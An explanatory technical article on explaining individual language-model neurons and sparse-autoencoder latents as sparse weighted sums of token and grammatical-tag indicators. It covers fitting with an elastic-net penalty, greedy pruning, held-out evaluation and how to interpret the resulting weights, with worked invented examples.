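# Explaining language-model features as weighted sums of tokens and grammatical tags

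## Features, tokens and grammatical tags

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what individual numbers stand for. One kind of answer is a linear explanation, a weighted sum with few enough terms for a person to read. It starts from a constant and adds a separate weight for each property the current word has, such as being "was", being a past-tense verb or beginning with a capital letter.

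Suppose some number inside a model runs high on past-tense verbs. With invented weights, its linear explanation might be:

activation ≈ 0.1 + 2.0 × (past tense) + 1.4 × (token is "␣was") + 0.5 × (capital letter)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and ␣ stands for a space. In the middle of a sentence, "dog" gets 0.1, "walked" gets 2.1 and "was" gets 3.5. If the model's actual values are close to these over a lot of text, a reader can use the three weights and the constant to predict when the value rises and roughly by how much.

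*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) has already applied this form of explanation to image classifiers. For one unit of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The same unit also responds, less strongly, to dog-like animals, which methods that inspect only a unit's strongest responses missed. Such methods leave out most of a unit's effect on the network's output, since the top 0.2% of images accounted for only about 1.5% of it on average. A sum fitted to all the images has to account for the weak responses too. It also keeps the size of each response, whereas a logical description such as "cat or dog" first reduces every activation to on or off.

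### Neurons and latents

A feature is one such number inside the network. It takes a value, its activation, at every position in the text.

The simplest feature is a neuron. At each position, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) keeps a vector x, which its layers update in turn. Its multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its own weights w, adds a constant v, and passes the result through a fixed curve σ, so its activation is σ(w·x + v). In GPT-2, the curve leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero, which is why people say that a neuron "fires" on some inputs and not others. GPT-2 medium, one of the models in Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, has 98,304 neurons.

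Many neurons fire on things that have nothing to do with each other. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several neurons at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the vectors x from the first. Its encoder computes

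f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here b is a learned offset, W has one row of weights for each unit, c holds one constant for each unit, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one unit. If a unit's row times (x − b) comes to 3.5 and its constant is −2, the activation is 1.5. If the product is only 1.2, the total is −0.8 and the activation is 0. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per active unit, each scaled by its activation. Training penalises the rebuilding error, and it also penalises activity, so that only a few units are on at a time. (Some designs enforce this directly: Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, keep the k largest entries of f and zero the rest.)

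Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, so "feature" can cover both neurons and latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, also have latents.

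A linear explanation is easy to confuse with the weighted sum inside an SAE. The SAE's sum is over latents and rebuilds the model's whole vector x, while a linear explanation is a weighted sum over words and grammatical labels that rebuilds the activation of a single latent or neuron.

The attention layers give x at each position information from earlier ones, so a feature can depend on any earlier token, but in a GPT-style model it cannot depend on later tokens.

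### Tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list before the network processes it. In GPT-2, this list has 50,257 entries. Common words have their own entries, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. The space before a word is usually part of the token, and a capital letter makes a different token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a common word therefore often has four forms.

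| Token | Where it typically turns up |
|---|---|
| ␣on | inside a sentence, as in "sat on it" |
| on | after an opening bracket, or inside a longer word |
| ␣On | at the start of a second sentence, or in a title |
| On | at the very start of a text or line |

The four are separate entries with separate numbers, and nothing in the list marks them as the same word. In the invented sum above, the extra 1.4 belongs to "␣was" alone, so "Was" at the start of a text gets 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.6, while "␣was" gets 3.5. A sum can give each form its own weight or merge the forms into one term. Merging shortens the sum but assumes that the feature responds to all the forms alike, and some features don't. Gurnee and colleagues looked at sets of neurons that fire on the same short string, such as "an", and split the cases by whether the string was a whole word, the start of a longer word ("an-agram") or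 the middle of one ("G-ig-an-tism"). Some near-duplicate neurons differed in how they responded to these cases.

Outside the Latin alphabet, a token can be smaller than a letter. The Arabic letter ث takes two tokens, one for each byte of its computer encoding. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that typically fires only on the last token of a split letter, and a different latent that fires on the first. A term for "Arabic character" that counts both tokens would therefore be wrong on one of the two.

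The opposite problem occurs when one token has several grammatical uses. BERT, an older language model, has a token "##s" for the ending of words missing from its vocabulary. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) notes that this token can mark a plural noun (books) or a present-tense verb (reads). The token has the same weight in both uses, so the sum needs a term for grammar to separate them.

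### Tags

A tag is a coarse label on a word in its sentence, such as noun, plural, past tense or capitalised. A few lines of code can check for a capital letter or a digit without error. Part of speech, tense and grammatical number depend on the sentence, and labelling millions of words by hand is impractical, so researchers use an automatic tagger. Gurnee and colleagues used labels from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find individual neurons that fire selectively on negation, plurals and particular verb forms.

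spaCy first splits the text into words. It turns each word into a vector that also reflects the neighbouring words, and a classifier scores every possible label for that vector and keeps the best. The classifier learned its weights from sentences that people had tagged by hand. In the English versions the labels are fairly fine, with one for a past-tense verb and another for a plural noun, and a set of rules then converts each into a part of speech plus properties such as tense or number.

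A tagger processes the whole sentence, so it can use words to the right of the target. In "They read it yesterday" and "They read it every day", it can use the last words to determine the tense of "read". A GPT-style model at the position of "read" has only "They read" as input, so none of its features there can distinguish the two sentences, although the tag does. A tense term will therefore be wrong for one of them, because the tag depends on words the model has not yet processed.

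Taggers also make mistakes, especially where the same spelling has two uses, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Even correct labels depend on the conventions of the annotation scheme. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used human-checked tags in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* and still encountered words like "well", "like" and "God", which the scheme sometimes counts as interjections, and "by", "after" and "since", which can be tagged as prepositions or conjunctions. Random tagging errors make a sum fit the feature less well than it would with correct tags. Systematic errors are harder to spot because the weights of individual tokens can compensate for them. If the tagger always mislabels one verb, for example, that verb gets its own token weight.

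The tags must then be mapped from words to tokens, since a tagger's words and a tokenizer's tokens don't share boundaries. Bondielli and colleagues match them by character position. They find every token that overlaps a word and use the leftmost one to represent it, because the word's identity first becomes available there. This is reasonable for a noun, but less so for a rare verb that the tokenizer splits just before "-ed", because at the leftmost token the model has not yet processed the ending that marks the tense. Putting the tag on the last token, or on all of them, would give a past-tense feature a different score. Contractions cause a smaller problem. spaCy divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", while GPT-2 divides it into "don" and "'t", so the leftmost rule puts both of spaCy's tags on "don".

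### The sum, and the probe that runs the other way

With tokens and tags in place, the general form is:

activation ≈ b₀ + (sum of token weights) + (sum of tag weights)

The constant b₀ is the sum's prediction where no other term applies. Each weight multiplies an indicator, which is 1 where its token or tag is present and 0 elsewhere. Exactly one token indicator is 1 at any position, but several tag indicators can be 1 together. For example, "Was" is a past-tense verb with a capital letter. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible token terms, not counting tags, so a fitting procedure has to set nearly all the weights to zero. Oikarinen and Weng used probabilities instead of indicators because whether a photograph shows a sled is a matter of degree, unlike whether a token is "␣was".

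Some of the plain-language descriptions people already give latents would fit this form easily. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether separately trained SAEs find the same features, lists latents for the token "yellow", for forms of the verb "to be" and for past-tense passives. Sun and colleagues report a class of latents whose activations relate to the part-of-speech tag.

The basic sum cannot capture some other features, because it gives the same prediction to any two positions that share a token and its tags, regardless of context. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires if the previous token contains a comma, which the sum can easily accommodate if we add indicators for the previous token. But a short list of tokens and tags will not accurately predict some latents that Sun and colleagues describe. Some of these track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others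 seem to track whatever topic the passage is about, so the same latent responds to casinos in one text and healthcare in another.

A linear explanation predicts the activation of one feature from many tokens and tags. Probing, which is older and much more common, works in the opposite direction, predicting a tag from the activations of many features. This is why Oikarinen and Weng call their method effectively the inverse of a linear probe.

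Even when a grammatical tag can be predicted well from a set of latents, it may be a poor predictor of each one. For example, a probe for past tense can do well by combining twenty latents that each fire on a handful of verbs, but the past-tense tag would predict each of those latents poorly. Bondielli and colleagues found something close to this in LLaMA-3-8B. Part of speech was easy to recover from its SAE latents, and a set of 498 latents did about as well as the full set of some 130,000, but the categories did not line up one-to-one with single latents. When they gave every word a random part of speech and retrained the probe, it still reached an accuracy of 0.54, against 0.88 with the real labels, so some of a probe's success comes from recognising particular words. A linear explanation includes both the word and the tag in the same sum, so the fit divides the weight between them.

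### Predicting a feature and explaining it

Predictive fidelity is how closely the sum matches the feature's activations on text not used to fit it. Causal faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires the explanation to remain accurate after someone changes the input or the network. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) similarly divides explanations of neurons into those based on comparing a concept with activations and those based on looking for a causal relationship.

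*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that shows how the first can hold while the second fails. A neuron fires only on "2000", but an explanation claims it fires on "2000" and "2001". Written as a weighted sum, the explanation gives the two tokens equal weight. Suppose the sum is scored on ten passages, five where the neuron fires hardest and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5%, so the score is nearly always perfect. But if "2000" is changed to "2001" in any of the passages, the sum predicts full activation and the neuron does not fire.

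More text would eventually expose that error, but text alone can't show whether the network uses a feature. Testing that requires changing the network. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open model, and traced how it chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "the men in the park". When they removed certain latents from the plural noun, the model switched to singular verbs. They also found that some latents active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb when altered. The tag "plural" might predict one of these latents very well, and a reader of the weighted sum would naturally but wrongly conclude that the latent helps the verb agree. The latent may still have some other effect that an agreement test wouldn't detect.

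*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats this as a structural limit on any explanation drawn from activations, because activations show only the contexts where a feature appears. The remedy is to run both kinds of test on the same feature, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic-script latent. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how Arabic each token looked, so a straight-line fit on that score would account for about 55% of its variance. When they ablated the latent by setting it to zero while the model ran, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

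## Fitting a sparse linear model to a feature

The most detailed published method for producing a linear explanation is Oikarinen and Weng's, which they built for neurons in image classifiers. We found no study that fits a linear model of tokens and grammatical tags together to the activation of a single language-model feature. Their method can be adapted to text, however, and most of its steps are ordinary regression.

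This example uses an invented latent and a text with eight equally common kinds of position. The word "set" appears in two of them because it can be a past-tense verb ("she set it down") or a noun ("a set of keys").

| Token | Activation | past tense | "walked" | "set" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ran | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| jumped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| set (verb) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
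| set (noun) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum 2 × past + 1 × walked reproduces the activation column exactly. A fitting procedure has to find it among all the weighted sums of the available columns.

### Sampling positions and building the matrix

The model is fitted to a sample of positions, each with the feature's activation, the token and its tags. The less often the feature fires, the more positions the fit needs. The treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used has human-checked tags for 252,284 tokens. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about 25 times in it, which is too few to estimate ten weights. For rare latents, the only practical source is millions of automatically tagged tokens, some of which will have incorrect tags.

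Oikarinen and Weng split their images at random, using 70% to fit the weights, 10% to decide how many terms to keep and 20% for the final test. For text, splitting by document is safer. An article about one tennis player repeats her name many times. If some of its positions are in the fitting set and others are in the test set, a weight for her name will look useful in the test even though it is useless on any other text.

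The indicator matrix has one row per position and one column per token or tag, as in the right-hand part of the table. In the vision version, the entries come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture.

Most of GPT-2's tokens occur too rarely in any sample to estimate their weights reliably, so the next step is to choose candidate tokens. One option is to take the most frequent ones. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, limited the words in their search to the 2,000 most common in their data. But this can leave out uncommon tokens that a feature may specialise in. Choosing candidates separately for each feature avoids this problem. Tokens can be ranked by p × (m − M)², where p is the token's share of positions, m is the feature's mean activation on that token, and M is its mean activation over all positions. The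 highest-ranked tokens account for the most variance between tokens.

A longer list of concepts doesn't always give better explanations. Oikarinen and Weng's explanations for the last layer of ResNet-50 reached an average correlation of 0.377 with the neurons when built from 8,438 concepts chosen to suit the images. The average was only 0.356 with 20,000 common English words, perhaps because that list was noisier and lacked some precise class names. It was 0.338 with the 1,000 class names alone.

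Fitting the model also requires choosing how coarse the tags should be. Sun and colleagues merged related tags in the Brown Corpus, such as those for singular and plural nouns, and tried to predict from each merged group whether a latent was on. No single group did well. A broader class of "meaningful words", made of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, did better, with a ranking score of about 0.8 for many latents in early layers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A regression can represent this class without anyone defining it beforehand by giving the five tags similar weights, but this takes five terms instead of one.

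### The penalised fit

Let a be the activation at position t, x the indicator for column j at that position, and w the column's weight. Oikarinen and Weng choose the weights that minimise

Σₜ (aₜ − b₀ − Σⱼ wⱼxₜⱼ)² + λ [ η Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − η) Σⱼ wⱼ² ]

The paper's printed formula omits the constant b₀, but its example explanations end in one. The first part of the objective is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, called the elastic net, with strength λ. The mix η is 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute values of the weights, which makes some weights exactly zero. The small penalty on squared weights makes the solution more stable when two columns are nearly the same. How such columns share weight affects how someone later interprets the sum.

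With token columns only, a short calculation shows what the penalty does. Suppose that a token occurs n times and that its activation exceeds the constant by r on average, with r positive. Ignoring the small squared part, its weight w minimises n(w − r)² + λ|w|, apart from a term that doesn't depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = r − λ/(2n), or zero if that is negative.

So the penalty subtracts more from rare tokens. With λ = 2,000, a token that occurs 10,000 times with an excess of 2 gets a weight of 1.9. A token with the same excess that occurs only 500 times gets a weight of zero, even though the feature responds to it just as strongly. Dividing each column by its standard deviation before the fit reduces this disparity, because the subtraction is then roughly proportional to 1/√n, but the penalty still subtracts more from rare tokens. Benchmarks such as ImageNet represent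 image classes evenly by design, so the problem affects class labels much less than words.

Raising λ removes more terms, so in principle one could raise it until only a handful remain. Oikarinen and Weng tried this and found that getting down to around five concepts was hard and unstable. They therefore use the penalised weights only to choose which columns to examine more closely.

### Pruning and refitting

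The closer look is a greedy search that adds one term at a time. In each round, the search takes the ten unused concepts with the highest penalised weights. It tries adding each one separately to the current sum, refits the weights without a penalty, and measures the sum's correlation with the neuron on the 10% validation set. The search keeps the best of the ten if it raises the correlation by at least 0.02. It stops when none does, or when the sum has ten terms. The final weights come from the same unpenalised fit on the training images, so the penalty does not shrink them. Each trial fits at most ten terms, so an explanation takes about 4 seconds on one graphics card.

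For the invented latent, suppose that the training and validation texts contain the eight kinds of position in equal numbers. In the first round, the search picks the past-tense tag, which has the highest correlation, 0.965. In the second, adding "walked" raises the correlation to 1, while adding "ran" raises it by only 0.004. The search keeps "walked", and no further term can improve the fit. The refitted weights are 2 for the tag and 1 for "walked", with a constant of 0.

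The tolerance of 0.02 limits how fine a distinction the explanation can make. If the activation on "walked" were 2.5 instead of 3, the tag alone would have a correlation of 0.990. The search would then stop at one term, and the explanation would omit that the latent responds 25% more strongly to "walked" than to other past-tense verbs.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested keeping the five terms with the highest penalised weights and refitting those weights. With SigLIP's concepts, this gave the same average correlation as the search, 0.377. With human labels it did slightly better, 0.314 against 0.292, though it used five terms where the search averaged 4.4. They still prefer the search because it adjusts the explanation's length to the neuron. However, a short explanation doesn't always mean that the neuron is simple. Their explanations for two vision transformers averaged only 1.5 to 2 terms.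 They attribute this to neurons being either clearly about one thing or very hard to interpret; a second term adds little in either case.

The published search algorithm needs changing for text because it ranks candidates by signed weight. A concept with a large negative weight comes last, and the search will usually end before testing it. Negative weights are needed to express exceptions, which are common in language. For example, if a latent fires on every past-tense verb except "was", the right explanation has a positive weight for the past-tense tag and a negative one for "␣was". Ranking by absolute weight would put "␣was" among the candidates.

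That may not be enough, because the algorithm also permanently discards any candidate that adds less than 0.02 to the correlation in the round where it is tested. Suppose that "␣was" makes up 0.5% of positions, other past-tense verbs make up 5%, and the latent is 2 on those other verbs and 0 everywhere else. The correlation between "␣was" and the latent is then −0.016. Even with a negative weight, "␣was" would add only 0.016 on its own, so the first round discards it. Once the past-tense tag is in the sum, adding "␣was" would raise the correlation from 0.95 to 1, but the search no longer considers it. Retesting discarded candidates after each addition fixes this and takes little extra computation.

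### Testing on held-out text

The last 20% of the data plays no part in choosing terms or weights. For each of its positions, the sum gives a prediction â, and

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where ā is the average activation. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. It can be negative on new text.

Oikarinen and Weng report correlations, which are insensitive to scale. A sum that always predicted half the true activation would have a correlation of 1, but for the invented latent its R² would be 0.52. With the best possible rescaling, R² equals the correlation squared, so their average of 0.377 on ResNet-50 corresponds to roughly 14% of the variance. (The best earlier method they tested scored 0.187, and all methods did far worse when the prediction replaced the neuron inside the network.)

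One vision model fills the matrix and a different one scores the explanation, so a concept earns less credit if its labels reflect errors peculiar to the first model. With text, this precaution is needed only for the tags, because there is no doubt about whether a token is "␣was". Tagging the test text with a second tagger would serve the same purpose.

### All positions, or only those where the feature fires

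Most latents are zero at almost every position, so some methods for describing them use samples that favor active positions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons. For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt included a list of only the tokens with non-zero activations, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the sample used by SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, as 12 windows of text around a latent's highest peaks, 7 drawn in proportion to activation and 10 drawn at random. These samples go to a language model that writes or tests a description, but a regression fitted to them would give active positions too much weight.

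The two choices estimate different quantities. For a token j,

E[a | j] = P(a > 0 | j) × E[a | j, a > 0]

A token-only fit on all positions estimates a latent's average activation over every occurrence of the token. A fit on active positions estimates only its average over the occurrences where it fires. If a latent fires at 4 on one in ten occurrences of "␣bank", the first fit predicts 0.4 for that token and the second predicts 4. Someone reading the second fit would expect a strong response every time the word appears.

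In the invented example, dropping the rows where the feature is zero leaves "walked", "ran", "jumped" and the verb "set". All four are past-tense verbs, so the tag column is 1 in every row and can't explain differences between them. The best sum becomes 2 + 1 × walked, where the constant now includes the tag's contribution. This sum has an R² of 1 on those rows, but it also predicts 2 for "the".

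Fitting on all positions is the right default for a claim about what a feature responds to, and Oikarinen and Weng do this. It wastes computation when the feature is rare, but a researcher can keep every active position, sample one in fifty of the rest, and give each sampled position a weight of 50 in the squared error. On average, this gives the same objective as the full text. A fit on active positions alone shows only what makes the feature fire more or less strongly, so it is best reported alongside a separate prediction of whether the feature fires at all.

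### Before or after the cut-off at zero

A latent sets negative values to zero, so a linear explanation can be fitted to predict either the latent's activation or its value before this step.

A latent's value can be easier to write as a weighted sum before the cut-off at zero than after it. Suppose the value before the cut-off is −2 + 2 × past + 1.5 × capital, where each indicator is 1 or 0. A lower-case past-tense verb gets 0, a capitalised word of another kind gets −0.5, and a capitalised past-tense verb gets 1.5, so the latent fires only when both conditions hold. No weighted sum of the two indicators can reproduce the activation after the cut-off, and the best one has an R² of 0.67 if the four combinations are equally common. A sum fitted to the values before the cut-off is exact, and replacing its negative predictions with zero gives the right activation in all four cases.

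The drawback of fitting before the cut-off is that the sum also has to account for differences that the cut-off erases. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a clear example, a neuron in a transformer where most weights are zero. Before the activation function, the neuron's value averages −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.1. It rises to between 3.5 and 3.9 on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and falls to between −7.2 and −6.4, mostly on "is" and "are". A sum fitted to these values would give large negative weights to "is" and "are", which are very common words. But the activation function maps both −2 and −7 to nearly zero, so later layers receive almost the same output on "is" as on an average token. In a sum fitted after the activation function, "is" and "are" would hardly matter, and most of the terms would be speech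 verbs.

The better target depends on the claim. A sum fitted to the value before the cut-off describes what raises or lowers that value, while a sum fitted to the activation describes what the neuron passes on. To compare them fairly, one can apply the neuron's activation function to the first sum's predictions and score both sums on the activation. This doesn't quite work for autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents at each position, because whether a latent is kept depends on the other latents as well as its own value.

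Further processing of the target can also lose information. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Bills and colleagues set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to a range of 0 to 10 and converted them to whole numbers. This is convenient for a prompt, but it can turn weak responses into zeros and is unnecessary for a regression.

### The most that tokens alone can explain

Before reading much into a tag's weight, it helps to know how well the best possible sum of tokens could do without any tags. Let T be the token at a position and g(T) any prediction that depends only on T. The average squared error splits into two parts:

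E[(a − g(T))²] = E[Var(a | T)] + E[(E[a | T] − g(T))²]

The first part is the variation between different occurrences of the same token, and no choice of g affects it. The second is zero if g predicts the average activation of each token. The lowest possible error is therefore E[Var(a | T)]. Since the total variance is the variance within tokens plus the variance between their averages, the highest possible R² is

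Var(E[a | T]) / Var(a)

The numerator sums p × (m − M)², the quantity suggested above for ranking candidates, over all tokens. Reaching the ceiling generally takes a separate weight for every token, so a short list will fall below it.

In the invented example, the activations average 1.125, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10.875. Each token except "set" has a single activation value, so its average predicts it perfectly. "Set" averages 1, which is off by 1 for both the verb and the noun. The squared errors add up to 2, so the highest R² that token weights alone can reach is 1 − 2/10.875 = 0.82. The past-tense tag alone predicts 2.25 for the four verbs and 0 for the rest, with a squared error of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which gives an R² of 0.93. This one tag beats every combination of token weights because it distinguishes the two uses of "set". A capital-letter tag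 could never do this, because the token already determines whether there is a capital letter.

With context-dependent tags, the ceiling rises to Var(E[a | T, tags]) / Var(a), but a short sum may still fall well below it. For example, a latent might have activation 2 on "set" as a past-tense verb and 0 everywhere else. The token and tag together determine its activation, but a sum of separate token and tag weights would need a weight of 2 on the past-tense tag and −2 on every other past-tense verb in the vocabulary. A practical fix is to add a column for the token-tag pair, though including such pairs makes the list of candidates much longer.

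Estimating the ceiling also requires held-out text. If a token occurs only once in the sample, its average equals its single activation, so the prediction looks perfect. For a feature that is pure noise, per-token averages appear to explain about V/N of the variance, where V is the number of distinct tokens and N is the number of positions. With 20,000 distinct tokens in 200,000 positions, that is 10%. Computing the averages on one set of documents and scoring them on another removes this inflation.

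Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this share for neurons in an English–Spanish translation network. They also measured the share that a word's position in the sentence accounts for. Some of their neurons show how widely the figures vary:

| Neuron | Variance explained by token | Variance explained by position |
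|---|---|---|
| 228 | 96% | 0.38% |
| 260 | 94% | 0.71% |
| 124 | 48% | 77% |
| 394 | 22% | 0.38% |
| 464 | 10% | 92% |
| 49 | 6.1% | 11% |

Token weights could account for almost all of neuron 260's variance, leaving little for a tag to add. For neuron 464, neither tokens nor ordinary tags would help much, but a few indicators for position would. Neuron 49 depends on something else. The two shares for neuron 124 add up to 125% because some words favour particular places in a sentence, so both columns include some of the same variance. All six neurons come from a list of those with close counterparts in separately trained networks, so they aren't a random sample. Bau and colleagues calculated the shares over a single test set, which probably makes the token figures somewhat too high.

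The network they studied is a recurrent one that reads whole words, so we can't infer much about a transformer's latents from its ceilings. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a reason to expect that the current token matters a great deal for those latents too. It compares a language model's internal vector at a position in running text with the vectors the model produces for single tokens. The vector for the token at that position was often nearly the closest match. But this result describes the vector as a whole, and a particular latent may respond to exactly the part that the token doesn't explain.

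### Antecedents

Several older methods use part of this approach. Mu and Andreas use the most similar vocabulary, with words and spaCy's part-of-speech tags in one search. Their network predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and their indicators record whether a word or tag appears anywhere in either sentence. The search combines these indicators using AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. One neuron's formula includes the condition that the first sentence contains a singular or plural noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody".

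To score a formula, Mu and Andreas first reduce each activation to on or off. They then divide the number of inputs where the formula and neuron are both on by the number where at least one is on. On the invented latent, the formula "past tense" would score a perfect 1, because the latent is on for exactly the four past-tense verbs. The score would not reflect the latent's stronger response to "walked". However, a formula can easily express "set AND past tense", the combination that a sum represents so poorly.

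In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) removed one word at a time from image captions and measured how much the network's final vector for the caption changed. They then fit a regression to predict this change, rather than a unit's activation, from the word, its grammatical role and its position, with extra terms for combinations such as a particular word in a particular role. They used a squared penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and tested the fit on the held-out half of the captions.

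The word alone explained 38% of the variance in a network trained to predict the next word and 48% in one trained to predict the picture. Adding role and position raised both figures. The combinations also exposed tagging errors. "Zebra" seemed unusually important as a noun modifier, partly because the parser often mislabeled the subject in phrases like "zebra browsing" as a modifier, while the network treated it as the subject. To study individual units, Kádár and colleagues listed the contexts with the highest activations and measured each unit's statistical association with words or grammatical roles. They also ran a regression that, like a probe, predicted a word's grammatical role from the activations of all the units, together with the word itself and the words before it. They then inspected the units with the largest weights.

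Gurnee and colleagues test single neurons in language models against both token properties and tags. For each yes-or-no property, they compute the fraction by which knowing it reduces the neuron's variance, which is the R² of a sum with a constant and one term. On the invented latent, these tests would give 0.93 for past tense and 0.37 for "walked". You can't tell from either number that the two properties together fit the latent exactly, or that "walked" adds 1 to what the tag already predicts.

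*Beyond Decodability* (2026) fits one regression on lexical and syntactic properties, then removes some of them to measure how much worse the fit becomes. The regression reconstructs a language model's representations but doesn't produce a short sum that a reader could interpret. In a check relevant to fitting tokens and tags together, a linear classifier using a word's fixed embedding, a vector that is the same in every sentence, correctly identified the word's grammatical role only 41.7% of the time. Role labels therefore carry a good deal of information that the word alone does not.

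## Reading the weights

A weight is the change in the predicted activation when its indicator goes from 0 to 1 and all the others stay the same. Two real positions can sometimes show this change for a tag. For example, the noun "set" and the verb "set" are the same token, but only the verb has a tense. A token's indicator usually can't change on its own. Changing a position's token to "␣was" removes the old token and normally adds the past-tense tag.

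It is easier to read a token's weight as its departure from what its tags already predict. In a fit without a penalty, this is exact:

token weight = mean activation on the token − (constant + average tag contribution on the token)

In the first invented sum, "␣was" had a weight of 1.4 but a predicted activation of 3.5, because the constant and the past-tense tag added the other 2.1. "Walked" had a predicted activation of 2.1 with no weight of its own, so someone who looked only at the token terms would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't respond to it. A token's weight also depends on the other terms in the sum. If other past-tense verbs make up 5% of positions and the sum has no tense term, the constant rises to about 0.2 and the weight on "␣was" to about 3.3, although the feature hasn't changed.

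A negative token weight often marks an exception, like the −2 on "␣was" for the latent that is 2 on every other past-tense verb. It doesn't mean that "␣was" suppresses the latent. The activation there is 0, just as it is on "table", and the negative weight only cancels the tag's prediction. (One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of the tokens that a general one would otherwise fire on.)

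### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose that a tag marks the digits 1 to 9, that the tokenizer has exactly one token for each, and that a latent is 1 on all nine tokens and 0 elsewhere. The sum could match this latent with a weight of 1 on the tag alone, a weight of 1 on each token and none on the tag, or a weight of 0.5 on the tag and on each token. All three give identical predictions on any text, so more text cannot help us choose between them.

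The same thing happens whenever k tokens always carry a tag and no other token does. The tag's indicator then equals the sum of the k token indicators. If the latent's activation on those tokens is c above the constant, the tag can have any weight t as long as each token has weight c − t. The squared error is the same for every t, so the penalty determines t.

With a penalty on absolute values (L1), the cost for t between 0 and c is

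t + k(c − t) = kc − (k − 1)t

This falls as t rises, so the penalty is smallest at t = c, with no weight on the tokens. It is then c instead of kc. With a squared penalty, the total is t² + k(c − t)². Setting its derivative to zero gives t = k(c − t), so the tag gets kc/(k + 1) and each token gets c/(k + 1).

For the nine digits, k = 9 and c = 1:

| Tag weight | Weight on each token | L1 cost | Squared cost |
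|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An L1 fit would therefore describe the latent only as a digit feature. A fit with a squared penalty would list the tag and all nine digits. Oikarinen and Weng's elastic net is so close to pure L1 that it would put all the weight on the tag unless c exceeded 792. Their greedy search would also select only the tag, since the tag improves the fit most in the first round and adding the digits then doesn't improve it further. Their image labels contain the same redundancy, because they add broader classes to the original ones. For example, every picture of a rabbit also counts as a "leporid".

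When the tokens have different activations and the L1 penalty is too weak to change the predictions, L1 sets the tag's weight to the median of the tokens' excesses over the constant, with one extra zero included. The extra zero is there because the tag's own weight is also penalized. If the latent is 1 on six of the digits and 0 on the other three, the sum with the smallest penalty has a weight of 1 on the tag and −1 on each of the three, for a total absolute weight of 4. Listing the six digits individually would give a total of 6. If the latent is 1 on only four digits, listing them gives the smaller total, so the sum omits the tag. At five digits, the two totals are equal. A change in the latent's response to one or two tokens can therefore turn "these four digits" into "digits, with three exceptions".

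Scaling the columns before the fit also changes how strongly an L1 penalty favors the tag. Dividing a column by a number multiplies the penalty on its original weight by that number. Suppose that each of the nine digits makes up 0.1% of positions. Without scaling, the total penalty on the nine token weights is 9 times the penalty on the tag weight. Dividing each column by its standard deviation reduces this to 3 times. Dividing by the variance leaves a difference of less than 1%, so the penalty barely favors the tag.

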